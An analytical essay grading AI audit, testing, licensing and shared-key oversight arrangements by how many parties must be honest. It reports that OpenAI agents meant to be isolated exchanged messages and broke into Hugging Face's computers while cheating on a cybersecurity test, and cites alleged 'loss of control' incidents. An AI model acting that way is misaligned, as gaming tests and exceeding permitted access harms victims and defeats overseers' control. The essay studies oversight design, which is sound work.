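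The paper recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that staff wait before moving between auditor and company, and that no client provide too much of an auditor's income. Other industries often set that limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI auditors, who would struggle to meet it because there are so few leading AI companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Candidates include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but the paper finds little evidence about any of these funding models and recommends none.

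The best evidence on motives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial of 473 industrial plants there. Under the existing rules, plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The trial put about half of the plants under new rules. The regulator assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

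Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. If all the plants reported as over the limit really were, more than half of the plants that passed were breaking the law. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Firms that worked under both sets of rules also reported more accurately under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from which firms did the audits. The plants cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions.

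The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The regulator could also punish plants, which gave them a reason to respond to honest reports. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in AI. A technician can return to the same chimney and measure it again, but two careful auditors can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users. Random assignment and a central fund don't require auditors to agree on this, but they do require a law or an industry pact, since no company would otherwise have to accept an auditor it had not chosen.

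A legal duty to undergo an audit does not guarantee either reform. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. This limits their power to refuse an audit, but Brundage and colleagues note that signing is voluntary and that Meta had not signed.

### Testing before release

Government institutes have tested models before release at some companies' invitation. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. It gave outside testers early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. OpenAI describes its work with independent labs as open-ended testing in which the labs apply their own methods.

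Taxpayers fund the institutes, so a company cannot threaten their income. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. But the institutes' testing is voluntary, so the company decides what an institute sees and whether to invite it again. For the public, the grade is still 2 of 2, at about AAL-1. Several testers improve the grade only where they look for the same danger. If one group tests for cyberattacks and another for deception, each danger has only one tester.

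The timing of such tests also limits what they can cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and they depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. An honest pre-release test may cover neither the internal use nor the monitoring.

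METR, a nonprofit, has tested finished models and also reviewed companies' own arguments that their risks are low. One such review examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI systems automating research. METR (2026) reports that it used a version of the report containing five passages removed from the public one, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Because METR saw the removed passages, readers don't have to assume that Anthropic cut nothing important. However, all of this evidence came from Anthropic, so the conclusion is still 2 of 2. METR also published its original review next to the updated one and explained the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed.

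METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the method to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A favourable conclusion about all four companies would be graded 5 of 5, since it would depend on honest disclosure by each company and diligence by METR. If each company independently had an 80 percent chance of disclosing everything important, the chance that all four did so would be only 41 percent.

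### Whose records METR used on the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR found in its August 2026 report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR also examined why they joined.

Different findings depend on different records. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. The public could therefore learn of the attack as long as one of the two companies was honest. Only the systems that ran the agents could log their reasoning, and OpenAI controlled those systems. METR's account of the agents' motives therefore depends on both the completeness of OpenAI's logs and METR's skill, which makes it 2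 of 2.

The number of similar incidents is even harder to establish, because a failed attack may leave no victim to report it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over records and punish it for destroying them, which makes concealment riskier than in a voluntary audit. However, a court cannot obtain logs that were never kept.

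### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, promised to do the same. These embedded evaluators could, in principle, remove part of the disclosure assumption, because they can look for evidence themselves instead of waiting for the company to select it. The terms of the first agreements differ widely:

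| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
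| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; agreed models and periods; employees whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a few models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | No results about models that only OpenAI uses; OpenAI may request redactions of other non-public information |

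NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms as three tiers, with SecureBio in the lowest and METR in the highest. Even with METR's access, the public still has to trust Anthropic not to hide things from its own risk teams or keep them in areas METR cannot enter. To hide things from its risk teams, a company would have to mislead many of its employees, which is harder than leaving a page out of a file. Under SecureBio's terms, Anthropic can withhold a bad review, so the public can learn very little from the absence of one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the first review.

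Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises the payment problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence, including holding no equity in the company, among the things evaluators need. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so Anthropic's fees would probably fall below a 10 percent threshold for financial dependence. But managers of a joint business group may care a great deal about a client that provides little of the whole firm's revenue, so that test would miss the conflict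 of interest.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first four evaluators as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Their assignments overlap only in part. Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. The four evaluators do not amount to a 1-of-4 safeguard, because some faults would be visible to only one of them.

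The rules on interviews weaken another safeguard, because one honest employee may not be enough to expose a problem, even with an evaluator in the same building. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, a condition that protects OpenAI from unfounded rumours. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

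The limits on publication are strictest for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one such model but cannot publish its results. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at the company. If Transluce found a danger in an internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, the public would depend on that committee alone to act, which is a grade of 1 of 1.

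Apollo and Transluce have both secured the right to explain the limits of their work. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights essential. Disclosing a refusal lets readers draw their own conclusions, as a financial auditor's qualified opinion does when a client withholds records. Readers can infer more from a refusal if refusals are rare. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property. If a company refuses many harmless requests on such grounds, a suspicious refusal is hard to recognise.

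Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible evaluators but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. On the assurance scale, METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2. It has the continuous presence of AAL-3 but not the authority to examine everything. The OpenAI pilots gave evaluators deeper access to models than a typical AAL-1 audit, but Transluce's six weeks fall short of the months that AAL-2 requires. Both companies chose their evaluators, so the public also has to assume that neither passed over a stricter one.

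Another weakness is that there are few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of the most advanced AI, with 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. If Apollo has not grown since, its team at OpenAI is about a third of its staff, and losing access would hurt it even if OpenAI pays nothing. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a problem that its methods miss could lead to wrong conclusions about both companies.

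### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The government would approve its standards. One way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

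Repeating an audit helps if the first auditor was careless. Suppose again that the disclosure is complete 80 percent of the time, and that each auditor independently finds a fault 60 percent of the time when it is complete. Repeating the audit raises the chance of finding a fault from 48 percent to 67 percent. But the second auditor sees the same disclosure, so repeating the audit cannot reveal what the company hid or raise that chance above 80 percent.

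The body could repeat only a fraction of audits, so most of its influence would come from deterrence. If cutting corners saves an auditor $200,000 and the body inspects one audit in ten, the auditor can expect to lose money by cutting corners only if getting caught costs more than $2 million. That is several times the estimated fee for an AAL-1 audit, but losing accreditation could cost a busy firm that much. Deterrence also requires that inspections reliably expose poor work and that auditors cannot predict which audits the body will inspect.

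That can fail, as it did at the PCAOB. Between 2015 and 2017, former and current PCAOB staff gave KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, confidential information about planned inspections, which KPMG used to revise audit files beforehand. KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay $50 million to settle the case.

Supervision therefore adds its own trust assumption, because a dishonest or careless oversight body would let poor auditors keep their accreditation. Whether this makes the public worse off depends on the body's powers. If it can only inspect audits and publish its findings, its failure leaves the public relying on the auditors alone, as before. If only firms it approves may audit AI companies, a captured body could exclude every strict auditor, and even many honest firms outside the system could not help. Brundage and colleagues try to reduce this danger by giving the body varied funding, letting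 several governments appoint and remove board members, and filling a significant share of seats with people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Letting independent auditors publish without accreditation would give the public another safeguard, if AI companies gave them access.

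## Grading licensing and certification bodies

A company can often ignore an auditor's opinion, but a licensing body decides whether the company may go ahead. A certification body has the same power where the law forbids selling a product without a certificate. Approving a dangerous product is a safety failure, and refusing or delaying a safe one is a liveness failure.

### Three ways to divide the power to approve

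Suppose a country has three expert bodies that can judge a product. The legislature can make one of them the sole licensor, require approval from all three, or let them compete as certifiers, with each applicant choosing one. If all three must approve, any one of them can block a product, whether it is dangerous or safe. If they compete, any one of them can let either kind onto the market.

The table assumes that each body independently misjudges 10 percent of safe products and 10 percent of dangerous ones, and that an applicant rejected by one competing certifier applies to the next.

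| Design | Dangerous products approved | Safe products refused |
|---|---|---|
| Single licensor | 10% | 10% |
| Joint approval by all three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Competing certifiers | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Majority vote of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A majority vote of the three bodies is better than a single licensor in both respects, as long as the bodies do not all rely on the same test results from the applicant.

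Large mergers already need approval from several competition authorities, because each major market has its own. Britain's authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in April 2023. The European Union approved the deal a few weeks later, but Microsoft could not complete it until October, after restructuring it to satisfy the British authority.

The table assumes that competing certifiers are equally strict, which makes them look better than they are. Suppose instead that two of them wrongly approve 5 percent of dangerous products and the third approves 40 percent. A developer who picks one at random gets a dangerous product approved about 17 percent of the time. A developer who knows which certifier is lax can engage in certifier shopping, applying there first and then to the other two if rejected, and succeed 46 percent of the time without bribing anyone.

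### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a single licensor for airliner designs. It lacks the staff to check every component, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees, who act for the FAA while the manufacturers pay their salaries. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how the FAA had certified the plane.

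The House Transportation Committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020) paid particular attention to MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down because of a reading from a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

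For the certification work the FAA delegated to Boeing, the system depended on the honesty of Boeing, the applicant, although formally it depended only on the FAA's. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer picks to do this work. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against these employees, for example when ranking staff for pay and furloughs.

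### The PIP breast implants

In the EU, makers of higher-risk medical devices choose among several dozen private certifiers called notified bodies, and a certificate from any one allows sale throughout the EU. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel until French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

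A British government review led by the health minister Earl Howe (2012) concluded that PIP had set out to deceive its certifier and its regulators. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, seems to have been easy to deceive. It visited the factory eight times in ten years without examining PIP's business records or ordering tests of the implants, according to a 2017 EU Court of Justice ruling on a German patient's claim. The court held that the rules of the time did not generally require a certifier to do either, although it had to act on evidence of a problem. French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

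Even if every other notified body in Europe had been scrupulous, that would not have protected anyone from PIP. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about how it made its saline implants, but PIP's European certificate stayed in force.

The EU's AI Act uses the same design for some AI products. The maker of certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may choose any notified body. The EU has postponed these rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

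### Oversight of AI models without a licence

Neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to release a general-purpose AI model, the kind that powers chatbots. China comes closer to requiring one. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The assessment covers political content as well as safety, so a grader would have to decide which harm to grade it against.

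The main American and European arrangements leave release to the developer:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What a favourable result gives the developer | Who can act if something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Evidence for use in a lawsuit | A state agency can suspend or end the checker's designation |
| California's AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit, normally the developer | A signed report without state endorsement | A state agency can remove the auditor from its registry |
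| EU powers over general-purpose models | The European Commission | Nothing formal | The Commission can fine the developer and have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| White House accord | The developer | Nothing formal | The developer's own board committee |

#### California

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813 (text reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026), covers "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 2028 how to designate them. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. From January 2029, the other law, AB 1405, will bar anyone not registered with the same agency from selling audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law.

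To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, methods and certifications. The law requires auditors to be competent and independent, but the agency does not have to check this before adding them to the registry. Anyone can file a complaint, and the agency may then investigate, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A developer can therefore look for the laxest auditor on the list.

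An unfavorable report may never reach the public. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the audited company a report that notes any gaps in the evidence, but not to publish it. The yearly reports that SB 813 requires from verifiers cover their methods, funding and governance, not their findings about particular models. A developer could commission an assessment, dislike the result and release the model anyway, since SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier.

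An earlier version of SB 813 would have given certified developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm their models caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). One lax certifier could then have prevented victims from suing. Under the enacted version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a judge or jury can still find the audit worthless.

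Both laws let the agency act against a bad checker, but neither provides for withdrawing a report the checker has already issued. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the agency must refer the case to the California Board of Accountancy for action.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards audit requirements. If a later law makes a favourable audit a condition of release, an open registry will become a system of competing certifiers with PIP's weakness.

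#### The European Commission

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can request documents and information (European Commission, *Article 91*). Its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code (*Article 92*). The Commission can then request that the provider comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (*Article 93*). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

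The European Commission can learn about problems with a general-purpose model from its panel of 60 independent experts, its whistleblower and complaint tools, and a channel for companies that build products on somebody else's model. Only the Commission can order such a model off the EU market, so the system is 1 of N for noticing a problem and 1 of 1 for acting on it. When the Commission tests a model itself, it does not have to rely on the provider's account.

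The Commission has so far relied mostly on asking companies questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. Some were about safety and security, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, were about training data and copyright. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). A provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, but the Commission needs other evidence to recognise a misleading answer.

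Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing use and test results. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff. A unit that small may be too slow to examine every major release, even if its staff are careful.

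#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the team and the auditor and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

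One honest layer of the four may be enough to notice a fault, but fixing it depends on the board committee, and the directors answer to the company's owners. The accord provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and Trump himself called it "self-policing," according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company that ignored its auditor would break a promise but no law, unless its public statements about the accord misled customers or investors.

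### Proposals for federal powers

Several proposals in Congress would give outsiders more power. The strongest is a Senate draft that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. The grade depends on who runs them, because if the companies do, the government's veto depends on their honesty, as the FAA's veto depended on Boeing's.

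A bipartisan House bill would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. This power is a safeguard against harm that has started or is about to start, and it is also 1 of 1.

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, comes closer to licensing auditors than models. The largest developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers would choose among the licensed firms, so the quality of the pool would depend on the supervising Commerce Department office.

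The draft would also have suspended, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Its safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Without their own rules, those states could not catch what the federal government misses. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, was reworking it in November to override only less stringent state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Under that version, one strict state could still protect its own residents, but developers would have more rules to satisfy.

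None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then decide which to revive.

### The case for a single regulator

Supporters of a single regulator can object that grading it "1 of 1" makes it sound like one person holding a key. A regulator has to give reasons for its decisions, and companies can appeal them and judges can overturn them. Legislators can cut its budget and question its head, and journalists can expose misconduct. Officials who expect this scrutiny have a reason to be careful, even if nobody overrules them.

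A single regulator also has the advantage of concentrating expertise, because AI has few qualified evaluators and three bodies would have to share them. Suppose one well-staffed regulator wrongly approves 5 percent of dangerous models, but splitting its staff produces three bodies that each wrongly approve 15 percent. A majority of the three would then wrongly approve about 6 percent, slightly more than the single regulator.

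The outside checks improve the grade more when each can act alone and in time. A court can do both when a regulator wrongly refuses permission, because the company knows about the refusal, has the money and the right to sue, and loses revenue every day it waits. If the regulator refuses 10 percent of safe models and the courts correct 70 percent of those refusals in time, 3 percent of safe models remain blocked.

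A company can appeal when the regulator wrongly rejects its model, but nobody is in the same position when the regulator wrongly approves one. The company will not appeal an approval. People whom the model might harm usually do not know what the regulator saw, and American courts require them to show a concrete and imminent injury. The EU's AI Act similarly gives model providers procedural rights, discussed in a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, but an outsider who thinks the Commission is too lenient can only complain and hope that it acts.

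Legislators and journalists can expose a bad approval but can rarely reverse it. The US Commerce Department, which licenses exports of advanced chips, had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. A newspaper investigation in November found that some approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records on 19 November, six months after the date they covered. In May the two chipmakers had not yet sent any of these chips to the buyers, and Nvidia says it later stopped supplying the model concerned, so critics had some time to respond. They might have none with an AI model, which a company could release the day it received permission.

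Foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. No court or legislature grounded them either. The second crash happened on 10 March 2019. China grounded the plane the next day, the EU followed on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The foreign regulators did not need the FAA's consent, but each grounding protected people only in that regulator's jurisdiction, and all of them came too late to prevent either crash.

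A single regulator's grade should therefore be close to 1 of 2 for wrongful refusals, because either the regulator or a court can correct the mistake. For wrongful approvals, the grade stays near 1 of 1 until the model is released, with some credit for deterrence. After the release, other checks can still limit the damage if somebody can withdraw the model.

### Remedies

Assigning certifiers at random removes the applicant's choice only if the applicant cannot draw again after a refusal. In the example with one lax certifier, a single random draw lets 17 percent of dangerous products through, but redrawing after each refusal lets 46 percent through, the same as free choice. After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened this part of its rules for medical devices. The 2017 regulation forbids manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose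 earlier refusals. It also requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The AI Act requires notified bodies to tell one another about certain refusals, but a refusal by one does not bind the others.

A common accreditor can expel the lax certifier from the pool, which in the same example would cut a determined shopper's success rate from 46 percent to just under 10. But a common accreditor also gives the certifiers a shared weakness, because they will all overlook any danger that its standard overlooks. SB 813 requires California's agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but they share an interest in standards that their products already meet.

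Appeals could protect safety as well as liveness if people other than the applicant could bring them. A law could let the regulator's dissenting experts, or a public advocate with access to the file, ask a separate tribunal to suspend an approval. The tribunal would need a short deadline, or one objector could keep a safe model off the market for months. It would also need its own technical staff, since judges who defer to the regulator's experts add little to the regulator's judgement.

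A regulator with a deadline needs a default outcome for applications it hasn't decided in time. If the default is approval, a slow or overloaded regulator causes safety failures. When it can examine ten models before the deadline and companies submit thirty, twenty go through unexamined, and a company with something to hide benefits from applying when the regulator is busy. If the default is refusal, the same backlog blocks twenty models, and an official can keep a product off the market by doing nothing.

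US drug law uses both default approval and default refusal. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. A trial involves a limited number of supervised patients, and the agency can halt it, whereas a bad drug on general sale can harm many more people before anyone notices. An AI regulator could similarly allow limited releases by default if the developer can switch them off, and refuse by default the publication of model weights, which nobody can recall.

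## Grading shared keys over model weights and chips

A regulator that refuses permission to publish a model's weights relies on the developer to obey, because anyone with a usable copy can publish it. Several parties can enforce a refusal themselves if they jointly hold a key needed to decrypt the weights or keep the chips working. The k-of-N arithmetic is the same as for any committee, but the grade also depends on where the key and the weights are when somebody uses them.

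### Four ways to share control

The pieces in Shamir's scheme are points on a line, and they leak information if the arithmetic uses ordinary whole numbers. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the third holder gets 16 and can work out that the secret is 16 minus a multiple of 3, which rules out two-thirds of all whole numbers.

Shamir's use of remainders removes the leak. After division by the prime 11, the three pieces are:

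- 7 + 3 × 1 = 10
- 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, which leaves 2
- 7 + 3 × 3 = 16, which leaves 5

Holders 1 and 2 recover the secret by doubling the first piece and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 after subtracting 11. Holders 2 and 3 triple the second piece and subtract twice the third, which gives 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, or 7 after adding 11. Holder 3 alone has only the 5, which could come from a secret of 0 with a slope of 9 or a secret of 1 with a slope of 5. Each of the eleven possible secrets produces a 5 with exactly one slope, so holder 3 learns nothing about the secret from that piece.

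Pooling the pieces, as in Shamir's cheque-signing device, puts the whole secret on one computer. A threshold signature avoids this because each holder computes part of the signature and nobody rebuilds the key. Suppose the signature on the message "4" is the secret times 4, which is 28 and leaves 6 when divided by 11. Holder 1 publishes 10 × 4 = 40, which leaves 7, and holder 2 publishes 2 × 4 = 8. Anyone can combine these as before, 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, and get the right signature without seeing either piece. In this toy version an outsider could divide by 4 and find the secret, so real schemes hide the numbers as exponents, as the KZG ceremony did.

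Other forms of joint control split no key at all. Under two-person authorisation, a guard or a program waits for a second approval before opening the door. With secure hardware, a sealed chip holds the key and uses it only under fixed rules. Each method can be bypassed at a different place:

| Method | What enforces the rule | Where someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Mathematics, until the holders rebuild the key | The computer that rebuilds it |
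| Threshold signature | Mathematics | Any machine that acts without checking the signature |
| Two-person authorisation | A guard or a program | The guard, or whoever can edit the program |
| Secure hardware | A sealed chip | The chip's maker, or anyone able to open the chip undetected |

### The internet's root key

The internet has relied on a shared key since 2010. The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses of computers, and digital signatures let software check that nobody has altered the answers. The signatures form chains that all lead up to one root key. Anyone who could secretly use that key could vouch for false addresses.

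ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key through an affiliate that runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the key stays inside hardware security modules, sealed devices that can sign without revealing it. Switching one on takes three of seven Crypto Officers, who must come from separate organisations unconnected with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Outsiders also hold the seven recovery pieces, five of which are needed to rebuild the key that protects the backups.

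Three dishonest officers could therefore approve a misuse, and five honest ones are enough to prevent it. A genuine signing also needs three officers, and according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, the organisers try to have at least four at each ceremony in case one cannot take part. If each officer independently has a 10 percent chance of dropping out, inviting three gives a 73 percent chance of a quorum and inviting four gives 95 percent.

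IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together, two controllers must open the two safes, and then three officers must activate the device. The statement gives the chance of finding a colluding group as less than one in a million, assuming that 5 percent of the people involved are dishonest.

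The claim holds if only one person can fill each of the administrator and witness roles. The chance that three or more of seven officers are dishonest is 0.38 percent. Each of the two safes has two possible controllers, so the chance that at least one is dishonest is 9.75 percent per safe. Multiplying these three probabilities by 5 percent for the administrator and 5 percent for the witness gives about one in 11 million. If five people could fill each of those two roles, the chance would be about one in 550,000, which misses the target. Substitutes help the ceremony go ahead, but they also give a conspirator more people to recruit.

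Both figures assume that each person's honesty is independent of the others'. The administrator, the witness and the controllers are all staff, so one employer could put pressure on all of them. If they acted together, only the officers could stop them, and the chance that enough officers were dishonest is the 0.38 percent, or about one in 270.

Even the protection the officers provide is partly physical. Their smart cards stay in safe deposit boxes at the facility, and the officers hold the keys to the boxes. IANA publishes the cards' PIN, "11223344", in its policy. Someone who drilled open three boxes would have everything the officers contribute, so the officers, like the cameras, outside auditors and public witnesses, protect the key mainly by making it hard to use without anyone noticing.

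A faulty lock tested the arrangement's liveness on 11 February 2020, when staff doing maintenance found that a safe's locking mechanism had a fault. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced a delay and said the contents were not at risk. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a participant's account, describes how a locksmith drilled into the safe over two days before the ceremony took place on 15 February. Any three of seven officers could have activated the key, but all seven depended on access to that safe.

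Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN normally signs about three months ahead, so without another ceremony, signature checks would have started to fail in July, according to Domain Incite (2020). The organisers discussed drilling open the officers' boxes. Myasoedov (2020) warned on the mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model.

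Davies (2020), in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*, described the compromise, in which four officers would send their credentials to four surrogates in Los Angeles. The surrogates were ICANN staff, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020). Seven people carried out the ceremony in April while the officers watched remotely.

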